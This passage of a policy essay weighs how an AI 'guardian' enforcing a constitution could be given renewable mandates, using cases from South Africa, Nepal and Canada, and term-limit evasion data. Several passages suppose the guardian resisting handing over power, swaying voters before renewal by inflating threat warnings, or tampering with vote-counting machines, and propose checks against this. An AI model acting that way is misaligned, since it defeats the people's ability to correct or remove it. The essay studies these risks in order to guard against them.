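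Ballotpedia notes that Oklahoma, unlike the other thirteen states, does not clearly make anyone responsible for putting the question on the ballot. Governor Kevin Stitt ordered a vote for April 2027, but the attorney general said that only the legislature could refer the question to voters. KGOU's *Former state lawmaker sues Stitt over call for Oklahoma constitutional convention* (2026) reports that Mark McBride, a former legislator, asked the state's Supreme Court to stop the vote even though he supports a convention. If a guardian's mandate continued unless people voted to end it, and no one was clearly responsible for calling that vote, the guardian could stay in power for decades without a review.

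### Deadlines in South Africa, Nepal and Canada

Deadlines work better when missing them has consequences. South Africa's interim constitution, which took effect in April 1994, gave an elected assembly two years to write a permanent one. The text needed a two-thirds majority and had to follow 34 principles that the parties had agreed on before the election. If the assembly could not reach that majority, the interim constitution provided for a referendum and, as a last resort, the election of a new assembly.

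The assembly adopted a text just before the deadline, in May 1996. The Constitutional Court found that parts of it violated the principles and sent it back, then approved a revised version in December. The interim constitution stayed in force until the new one replaced it in February 1997, so the country was never without a constitution.

Nepal's deadline was easier to move. Its 2007 interim constitution also provided for an elected assembly, which had two years from May 2008 to write a permanent text. The assembly extended its own term four times. The Supreme Court ruled out further extensions, and the assembly dissolved in May 2012 without agreeing on a constitution. Nepal had no legislature until it elected a second assembly in November 2013, and the chief justice led the government for the last eight months of that period. The permanent constitution took effect in September 2015, after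 the interim one had been in force for more than eight years.

Both countries kept their basic rules in force after the deadline, which limited the damage in Nepal. The difference was that Nepal's assembly could postpone its own deadline. Whoever benefits from a guardian's mandate should not be able to extend it.

Canada sets a time limit on exceptions to its constitution. Section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms lets a legislature override certain rights for up to five years and renew the override any number of times. A legislature can also normally sit for at most five years between elections, so voters usually have a chance to change the government before the override comes up for renewal.

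In 1988 Quebec used this power to override rights and protect a law requiring outdoor commercial signs to be only in French. When the override was due to expire in 1993, the government let it lapse and allowed other languages on signs if French was more prominent. In 2019 the province used the power again to protect a ban on religious symbols for some public employees, including teachers and police officers, and it renewed that override in 2024. Both times, the expiry date forced the government to decide publicly whether to keep the override.

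### What repeated renewal adds up to

Suppose a guardian's mandate needs renewal every 20 years, and each renewal has an independent 90% chance of success. The mandate has an 81% chance of surviving the first two votes, a 53% chance of surviving the first six, and a 48% chance of surviving the first seven. The seventh vote takes place in year 140, so the median life of the mandate is 140 years. The mean is 200 years, because a few mandates would last far longer than most.

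| Chance of renewal at each vote | Median with 5-year terms | Median with 20-year terms | Survives the vote in year 100 (20-year terms) | Survives the vote in year 1,000 (20-year terms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 years | 80 years | 33% | about 1 in 70,000 |
| 90% | 35 years | 140 years | 59% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 70 years | 280 years | 77% | 8% |
| 99% | 345 years | 1,380 years | 95% | 61% |

These figures are for a mandate that can end only at a vote. If coups, war and technical failure add a constant risk of 0.5% a year, the median for the 90% example falls from 140 years to about 75.

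Renewal votes are useful if people usually renew a guardian that works and reject one that doesn't, so a high chance of renewal isn't good in itself. If a fault appears at a random time during a 20-year term, the next vote is ten years away on average. If voters would still renew the faulty guardian 90% of the time at each vote, it would stay in power for another 190 years on average. If they recognised the fault and voted it out half the time, the average would be 30 years, or seven and a half with five-year terms.

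Short terms therefore limit the damage from a bad guardian, but they create more chances to lose a good one. With five-year terms and a 90% chance of renewal at each vote, the median mandate would last only 35 years, even if the guardian never made a mistake. The right length depends on how well voters can tell a good guardian from a bad one, which depends on what they can find out about it between votes.

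### Four kinds of mandate

An indefinite mandate prevents opponents of the settlement from waiting for the guardian to leave, as they could with many foreign guarantors. It also avoids a political fight every few years over whether to keep the guardian. But correcting a mistake then depends entirely on the override, and people may not agree to use it until the harm is obvious. *AGI and Lock-in* describes AI-based institutions that would pursue their values until an outside force stopped them or the values implied they should stop. A designer who chose an indefinite mandate would have to write that second kind of stopping point into the guardian's goals, for example by making it give up power whenever two-thirds of voters asked it to.

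If officials fail to organise the vote, as in Oklahoma, a sunset means that the guardian loses its power instead of keeping it. A party that controls the legislature could therefore end the mandate by refusing to schedule a vote. To prevent this, an independent election body should call the vote automatically, and the rules might allow a single extension of a few months if a disaster made voting impossible.

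The guardian's goal also has to be compatible with the end of its mandate. If its goal is to keep the constitution in force for as long as possible, it has a reason to resist giving up its powers, since the constitution might be less safe afterwards. Its makers should give it the goal of enforcing the constitution during the mandate and then handing over its powers. They could add a physical limit in case training fails to instil this goal. For example, police and military machines could need fresh authorisation from several human institutions at the start of each term, and stop taking the guardian's orders without it.

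A scheduled review that leaves the mandate running by default is less likely to cause an accidental gap in enforcement. It suits a guardian with narrow powers, such as one that only detects banned weapons, because correcting it late would do less harm. It is a poor fit for a guardian that controls an army. The American votes suggest that people rarely choose a major change when doing nothing keeps things as they are, and a guardian might need correcting even when most people have noticed nothing wrong.

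The fourth option is to lengthen the mandate in steps as trust grows. Terms might last 2, 4, 8 and 16 years, then 20 years each. The first four votes would come in years 2, 6, 14 and 30. Fixed 20-year terms would allow only one vote in those 30 years. If each vote had a 90% chance of renewing the mandate, the median mandate would last 90 years.

It is hard to know how much to trust a guardian with a good record. Thirty years without a serious failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly failure rate was below about 10%. Those years might also have been unusually peaceful, or the guardian might have behaved well because its terms were still short. It should therefore get a longer term only if it has avoided serious failures and outside experts have inspected the system, tested the override and checked how the guardian handled its hardest cases. Even then, terms should have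 a fixed maximum length, because no record collected over a few decades would justify a permanent mandate.

For a guardian with real power over a country, the stepwise version with a sunset at the end of every term seems the best of these options. It gives people the most chances to remove the guardian when they know least about it, and the mandate lapses if nobody renews it. An indefinite mandate would make sense only if a gap in enforcement were more dangerous than an undetected fault, and it is hard to see how a designer could know that in advance.

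### Signs that renewal is failing

A vote can take place on time and still give people no real control. The table lists four ways this can happen and what an observer could look for.

| Failure | Mandates most at risk | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Routine renewal | Default continuation, and any mandate after several easy renewals | Many blank ballots; similar margins after good and bad terms; nobody makes a serious case against renewal |
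| Capture of the renewing body | Any mandate that a small body can renew | Officials choose their own reviewers; rules on membership or counting change shortly before a decision |
| Influence by the guardian | Any mandate with a vote, especially a stepwise one | Warnings of danger increase before votes and fade afterwards; critics face more investigations; outsiders can't check the guardian's claims |
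| Gap in enforcement | Sunsets, including stepwise ones | No trained human replacements; failed handover exercises; politicians or armed groups plan around the expiry date |

An indefinite mandate avoids the failures of renewal votes, but people who use an override to end it can still face a gap in enforcement. They would probably be less prepared for that gap, because no expiry date had forced them to plan.

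Large majorities for renewal don't prove that the process has become routine, because the guardian may be doing well. A better test is whether support falls after a bad term. The state could fund a group to investigate the guardian and argue against renewal, so that voters hear the case against it even when no party wants to make it. This would partly address Dinan's worry that questions put to voters automatically get too little discussion.

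Capture is easiest when the people the guardian restrains, or those who profit from it, choose the reviewers. Tulsa Today's *Who Rewrites OK'S Constitution?* (2026), an opinion piece about Oklahoma's possible convention, raises the question of whether sitting legislators should be able to appoint themselves to a body that proposes new limits on their own power. The same problem arises when a guardian's mandate comes up for renewal. A president might want to remove a guardian that enforces term limits, while the company that maintains it might want to keep the contract. Neither should choose the reviewers, and a vote of the whole electorate is harder to capture than a vote by a small board.

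But a direct vote gives the guardian more people to influence. If 48% of voters supported renewal, the guardian could persuade another 3% to switch sides by emphasising real dangers, without falsifying anything, and renewal would pass with 51%. A system with the goal of protecting the constitution might do this even if nobody had designed it to seek power. The makers could forbid it to comment on its own renewal and require it to publish its threat assessments on a fixed schedule, so that a sudden increase in the reported threat before a vote would stand out.

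People should also run and count the vote without the guardian's help. Michigan's 2026 procedure is a reasonable model. County canvassers compared the unofficial results with printed tapes from the voting machines, and a state board of two Democrats and two Republicans then unanimously certified the outcome, according to CBS News' *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certify midterm election results* (2026). But a count for a vote on an AI guardian should start from paper ballots, since the guardian might be able to tamper with the machines.

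The handover has to begin before the mandate expires to avoid a gap in enforcement. If voters refused renewal a year before the end of a term, human officers could take over one region or service at a time while the guardian still protected the rest. The country would also need to rehearse the handover regularly, perhaps by having human forces run one district without the guardian for a month each year. If those forces can't run the district alone, voters don't have a free choice at the next renewal, because ending the mandate would leave nobody able to enforce the constitution.

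## A worked example with presidential term limits

Suppose a designer asks an AI guardian to enforce only the rule that nobody may serve more than two terms as president. Few constitutional rules are easier to check, since anyone can count the years. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* that this clarity makes term limits hard to ignore. They give the example of China, whose government routinely violates the constitution's guarantee of free speech but has left the clause in place. However, the legislature removed the term limit in 2018, with 2,958 of 2,964 votes in favour, to let Xi Jinping stay beyond ten years.

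Term limits are also common. NDI's *Holding the Line* reports that 43 of the 45 African countries with executive presidents adopted them. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) describes them as precommitments, by which a people restricts its own ability to keep a popular leader. They are a demanding test for a guardian because the voters who agreed to the limit may later want to undo it.

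### How often presidents try to stay

Versteeg and colleagues looked at all 234 cases, across 106 countries, in which a president reached the end of the last permitted term between 2000 and mid-2018. In 60 cases (26%, though the researchers call it about a third), somebody made a serious attempt to get round the limit. Outside the strongest democracies, the share was about half.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
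|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Asking a court to remove or reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Restarting the count under a new constitution | 5 | 5 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |
| All methods | 60 | 40 |

In this table, an attempt counts as a success if it got past the limit, even if the president then lost office. For example, a court allowed Senegal's Abdoulaye Wade to run again in 2012, but voters rejected him.

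Public resistance stopped 12 of the 15 amendments that failed. The president's own party stopped two, in Zambia and Nigeria, and a court stopped one, in Colombia. Courts more often helped the president, playing some part in 30% of the successful evasions.

The most far-reaching amendments succeeded most often. All 16 attempts classed as abolishing the limit succeeded, while 11 of the 15 that would have added one more term failed. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that presidents ask for as much as they are strong enough to get. If so, an easy victory may show how much a president already controls.

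*Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan 2026), a report for the democracy watchdog Freedom House, brings the cases up to July 2026. In at least 36 countries, the current head of state has changed the rules on term limits or benefited from such a change. More than 85% of these leaders govern countries that Freedom House rates Not Free. The report doesn't give rates of attempt or success, so the figures for 2000–2018 remain the best basis for a calculation. One of its cases makes courts look more useful. In 2024 Senegal's Constitutional Council, with strong support from civil society, blocked President Macky Sall from delaying an election.

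How a leader came to power is only a limited guide to whether they will try to evade term limits. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies found that ten of the fourteen African leaders who had evaded limits came to power through a coup, civil conflict or military support. But in the worldwide data, democratically elected leaders made 46 of the 60 attempts.

For a guardian, most of these methods fall under four routes: open breach, lawful amendment, a friendly court ruling and a new constitution. A delayed election counts as an open breach unless a court approves it. Installing a controllable successor breaks no rule, so a guardian could do nothing about it, whether the text was fixed or amendable. Vladimir Putin used this method in 2008, when he became prime minister under President Dmitry Medvedev. It often fails even without an enforcer, as it did in Kenya in 2002, when Daniel arap Moi's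 chosen candidate lost the election.

### Open breach

Getúlio Vargas could not lawfully stand in the Brazilian election due in January 1938. His government publicised a forged document describing a communist plot, and Congress granted him emergency powers. In November 1937 he closed Congress with the army's support, cancelled the election and imposed a new constitution. He stayed in office until the army removed him in 1945.

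A guardian should act the same way here whether the text is fixed or open to amendment. It should keep the election on schedule, stop taking the president's orders when his term ends, and refuse to close Congress. But a guardian that believed the forged plot was real might have helped Vargas carry out the breach.

Such breaches have become rare. Versteeg and colleagues found none after 2000, while Ginsburg and his co-authors recorded nine between 1870 and 1993. But the count of zero depends on a generous reading of events in Niger in 2009, when the Constitutional Court ruled against President Mamadou Tandja's plan for a referendum to extend his time in office. Tandja replaced the judges and governed by decree without the parliamentary approval the constitution required. A guardian should treat that as an open breach, even though a referendum followed.

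Election delays are less clear-cut because the danger cited to justify them may be real. Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the year President José Eduardo dos Santos was due to finish his term, but he put off the next presidential election until 2012. A guardian could avoid deciding how much time a country needs if the settlement allowed a postponement but transferred power on the original date to a caretaker who may not stand for election. The president would then gain no extra time in office from the delay.

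### Lawful amendment

Argentina changed its limit by agreement between the main parties. In 1994 President Carlos Menem won the right to run for immediate re-election, and in return the opposition got shorter terms and other limits on the presidency. The amended text counted the term he was already serving as his first. He was re-elected in 1995 and left office in 1999.

Brazil also amended its constitution in 1997 to allow immediate re-election, and President Fernando Henrique Cardoso won a second term the next year. A newspaper published recordings in which deputies described taking money for their votes on the amendment, and two of them resigned. Cardoso left office when his second term ended in 2003.

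Colombia's Congress amended the constitution in 2004 to let President Álvaro Uribe seek a second term, and later approved a referendum on a third. The Constitutional Court stopped the referendum in 2010, although Uribe's approval was as high as 90% in some polls. The judges found procedural defects by seven votes to two, and held by five to four that the change would replace the constitution, which only a constituent assembly could do. Uribe stepped down. Colombia returned to a single term in 2015, according to *Term limit*, an online encyclopedia article.

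A guardian enforcing a fixed text would have blocked all these changes, including Argentina's compromise. If its founders had fixed a two-term limit, it would also have blocked a change to a stricter one, such as Colombia's in 2015. A guardian enforcing an amendable text would check that the proposal had the required majority and that legislators and voters were free to reject it. Brazil's bribery allegations show how hard these checks are, because the guardian would have to decide whether a few bought votes made the amendment invalid, perhaps after the president had started his new term.

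El Salvador is a harder case because President Nayib Bukele's allies changed the institutions first.

1. In May 2021, the legislature dismissed the five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber and chose replacements.
2. That September, the new judges ruled that Bukele could seek a second consecutive term. He won it in 2024.
3. In January 2025, legislators completed a change to the amendment procedure. One legislature could now amend the constitution by a three-quarters vote, where two successive ones had previously had to agree.
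4. In July 2025, they used the new procedure to abolish the term limit and lengthen terms from five years to six.

The constitution listed alternation in the presidency among its unamendable principles. A guardian with orders to protect that principle would have rejected the last step and probably the second. A guardian that checked only whether each vote reached the required majority might have accepted every step. To stop the sequence at the first step, a guardian would have had to decide whether the legislature had lawful grounds for dismissing the judges.

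Applying any relaxation of the limit only to people who had not yet been president would reduce the need for such judgements. Similarly, a new Greek electoral law normally takes effect only at a later election. The incumbent was the intended beneficiary in 54 of the 60 attempts. Under this rule a country could still decide that one term is too short, as many people in South Korea believe, but the president in office would gain nothing. The rule would need the strongest protection in the settlement. It wouldn't stop a president from changing the limit for an ally, as happened in Turkey before Recep Tayyip Erdoğan became president.

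### A friendly court ruling

Honduras protected its term limit as strictly as any country. Its constitution allowed one four-year term, forbade amending that rule and imposed a ten-year ban from public office on anyone who advocated changing it. In 2009 the army arrested and exiled President Manuel Zelaya over a planned referendum that his opponents saw as a step towards re-election.

Less than six years later, the Supreme Court removed the limit after a former president and fifteen members of Congress challenged it. The judges relied on human rights treaties that Honduras had ratified before it adopted its 1982 constitution. They held that the ban on re-election violated free expression and the right to take part in politics, and that no pressing public need justified it any longer. President Juan Orlando Hernández then won a second term in 2017.

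A guardian with a fixed text would have enforced the limit despite this ruling. A guardian with an amendable text should do the same, because a judgment is not an amendment. The exception is a settlement that gives living judges the last word on what the constitution requires, which in Honduras would have ended the limit. But a guardian that can overrule the Supreme Court whenever it finds a judgment unconvincing becomes the highest court itself.

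A compromise is to let courts interpret everything except a short list of numerical rules, including the number and length of presidential terms. Courts could still enforce these rules, as Colombia's did in 2010, but only an amendment could loosen them.

Even a numerical rule needs careful wording. Burundi's 2005 constitution said that the president "is elected by universal direct suffrage" for a term renewable once. The legislature had chosen Pierre Nkurunziza for his first term under a special procedure, so he argued that this term didn't count toward the limit. The Constitutional Court agreed in 2015, after the court's vice president fled the country, citing death threats. A guardian that followed the words literally might have agreed too. The settlement should count all time served as president, however the person gained the office.

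The drafters' intent may not settle the matter either. In 2017 Bolivia's constitutional tribunal let President Evo Morales run again, partly because the drafters had originally wanted unlimited terms and accepted a limit only as a compromise. An AI system with a perfect record of the drafters' views might have found the same evidence. It should give more weight to the compromise than to what one side had wanted, because the compromise is what the other side accepted.

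Courts outside a president's control can check domestic rulings that loosen term limits. In 2018 the Caribbean Court of Justice restored Guyana's limit after a domestic court had ruled against it. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that there is no human right to indefinite re-election, which contradicted the argument that judges in Honduras, Nicaragua and Bolivia had used. Bolivia's own tribunal adopted that position in 2023, but Morales had already run in 2019 and resigned amid protests over the result. A guardian could suspend any domestic ruling that loosens the limit until an outside court has reviewed it, as long as that court acts before the next election.

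### A new constitution

Peru's 1979 constitution barred Alberto Fujimori from immediate re-election. In April 1992 he closed Congress and purged the courts with the army's support. An elected assembly then wrote the 1993 constitution, which allowed two consecutive terms, and he won again in 1995. Congress later declared that his first term didn't count because he had begun it under the old constitution. This let him run for a third time in 2000.

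Hugo Chávez in Venezuela relied on voters instead of the army. The constitution in force when he took office in 1999 also barred immediate re-election. He called a referendum on electing an assembly to write a new one. The existing constitution had no procedure for this, but the Supreme Court allowed it. That December, voters approved the new constitution, which lengthened presidential terms and allowed one immediate re-election. In 2007 they rejected a package of changes that would have ended the limit, but in 2009 they voted to abolish it.

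Togo's legislators made the change without a popular vote. In 2024 they adopted a parliamentary constitution, according to Grothe and Vaughan. President Faure Gnassingbé then took a powerful new post, president of the Council of Ministers, which has no term limit.

A guardian enforcing a fixed text would reject any new constitution. It would have stopped Fujimori and Chávez, but it would also stop a country that wanted a new start for good reasons. A guardian enforcing an amendable text could accept a replacement only if the text included a procedure for one. Where no such procedure exists, as in Venezuela in 1999, the guardian would have to decide whether a free popular vote can authorise a replacement anyway. The guardian's makers should answer that question themselves by writing a replacement procedure.

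They could also count every year in office towards the limit, whichever constitution was in force, so that no president could restart the count by replacing the constitution. Argentina's decision to count Menem's first term is a model. To work in a case like Togo's, the rule would also have to cover any office with the main powers of the presidency.

This restriction would probably not discourage many genuine reforms. Versteeg and colleagues think presidents rarely write a new constitution just to stay in office, because a constituent assembly is hard to control. After Robert Mugabe called for a new constitution in Zimbabwe, he ended up with the country's first term limits.

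### The chance of surviving five tests

Each time a president reaches the end of the last permitted term, the limit faces a test. In the worldwide data, somebody got past the limit in 40 of 234 tests:

(60 / 234) × (40 / 60) = 17.1%.

If each test independently carried the same 17.1% risk, the chance of surviving five in a row would be (1 − 0.171)^5, or 39%. With two five-year terms per president, five tests would take about fifty years.

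The next table removes one route after another and assumes that presidents don't switch to a different one.

| What the guardian stops | Successes left | Risk at each test | Chance of surviving five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 17.1% | 39% |
| Open breach, not counting delayed elections | 40 | 17.1% | 39% |
| Open breach and delayed elections | 37 | 15.8% | 42% |
| These and friendly court rulings | 32 | 13.7% | 48% |
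| These and new constitutions | 27 | 11.5% | 54% |

A guardian that stopped only open breaches would make no measurable difference to a modern term limit. If it also stopped delays and court rulings, the limit would still be slightly more likely to fall than to survive. Of the 32 successful evasions it would not stop, 25 used amendments, five used new constitutions and two used successors the president could control. Amendment alone would give the limit a 43% chance of falling within five tests.

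Term limits are less likely to survive in the countries most likely to want a guardian. Outside the strongest democracies, about half of presidents tried to stay past their limit. If two-thirds of them succeeded, as in the full data, a limit would have a 13% chance of surviving five tests. Stopping open breaches, delays and court rulings would raise that chance to only about 21%, assuming presidents used the same mix of routes.

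Presidents do switch routes, as Morales did when he went to the tribunal after losing a 2016 referendum on the limit. If all eight presidents who succeeded through delays or court rulings had tried amendment instead, and 62.5% of them had succeeded, the guardian would have prevented three successes instead of eight. The chance of surviving five tests would be 42% instead of 48%.

A guardian could also weaken public resistance, which has stopped most failed amendments. In eight of the twelve cases where resistance won, the president had pressed on and caused major unrest. Protesters set fire to part of Paraguay's Congress in 2017 and to Burkina Faso's parliament in 2014, and both presidents gave up their plans. A guardian would have a duty to protect those buildings. If its policing had let all eight amendments pass, the total would have returned to 40 successes, and the limit would have been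 no safer than without a guardian.

Some countries enforce presidential term limits far better than average. No president has served a second term under Mexico's 1917 constitution, although legislators relaxed its ban on re-election in the 1920s. Álvaro Obregón won re-election in 1928, but an assassin killed him before he took office, and Congress restored the full ban in 1933. The next fifteen presidents, from Lázaro Cárdenas to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, all left after one term. At the worldwide rate of evasion, the chance of all fifteen doing so would be only 6%.

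The party that governed Mexico for most of that time had reason to keep the limit, because regular turnover let it promise offices to ambitious politicians who stayed loyal. A designer may therefore protect a term limit better by giving powerful people a stake in turnover than by adding another enforcer.

In *Constitutional End Games*, Dixon and Landau (2020) argue that would-be authoritarian presidents will more readily accept a term limit that lets them return after a break, and that other parties can grow stronger during that break. The risk is that a president keeps control while formally out of office, as Putin did before he returned to the presidency in 2012. A guardian would make voluntary compliance less important, but a softer limit might still reduce the pressure to abolish it.

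### A checklist for judging the guardian

A reviewer could use these questions to judge a guardian that enforces a term limit.

1. Does the proposal deal with lawful amendment? Amendments account for 25 of the 40 recorded successes, so a promise to prevent coups is not enough.
2. Can the sitting president benefit from a change? The incumbent stood to gain in 54 of 60 attempts. A relaxed limit should apply only to people who have not yet been president.
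3. Does all time in office count? The rule should cover terms under an earlier constitution, as in Fujimori's case, terms without a popular election, as in Burundi, and equivalent offices, as in Togo.
4. Who holds power if an election is late? Dos Santos gained ten years from delays in Angola. A caretaker should take over on the original date.
5. Can a domestic court remove the limit by itself? The Honduran court did so although nobody could lawfully amend the rule.
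6. Are the judges and the amendment procedure as well protected as the limit? In El Salvador, Bukele's allies changed both before they abolished it.
7. How will the guardian tell whether a vote was free? In Rwanda, 98.9% of voters approved the amendment that let Paul Kagame stay. To judge such a result, the guardian needs evidence about the opposition's freedom to campaign and the voters' freedom to refuse.
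8. Can people still resist? Public opposition stopped 12 of the 15 failed amendments. The guardian should protect strikes and large demonstrations even while it prevents arson.
9. Does it distinguish talk from action? CREW's *Presidential term limits and the 22nd Amendment* tracks Donald Trump's repeated talk of a third term, as well as his remark that it is "pretty clear" he may not run again. A guardian should leave such talk to voters and act only on concrete steps, such as an order to put an ineligible candidate on the ballot. Honduras's punishment of mere advocacy is a poor model.
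10. Has the designer calculated the remaining risk for this country? The worldwide data give a 39% chance of surviving five tests, but the estimate is 13% outside the strongest democracies, and Mexico's limit has survived fifteen. The proposal should explain which record is the best guide and which of the 40 successes its guardian would have prevented.
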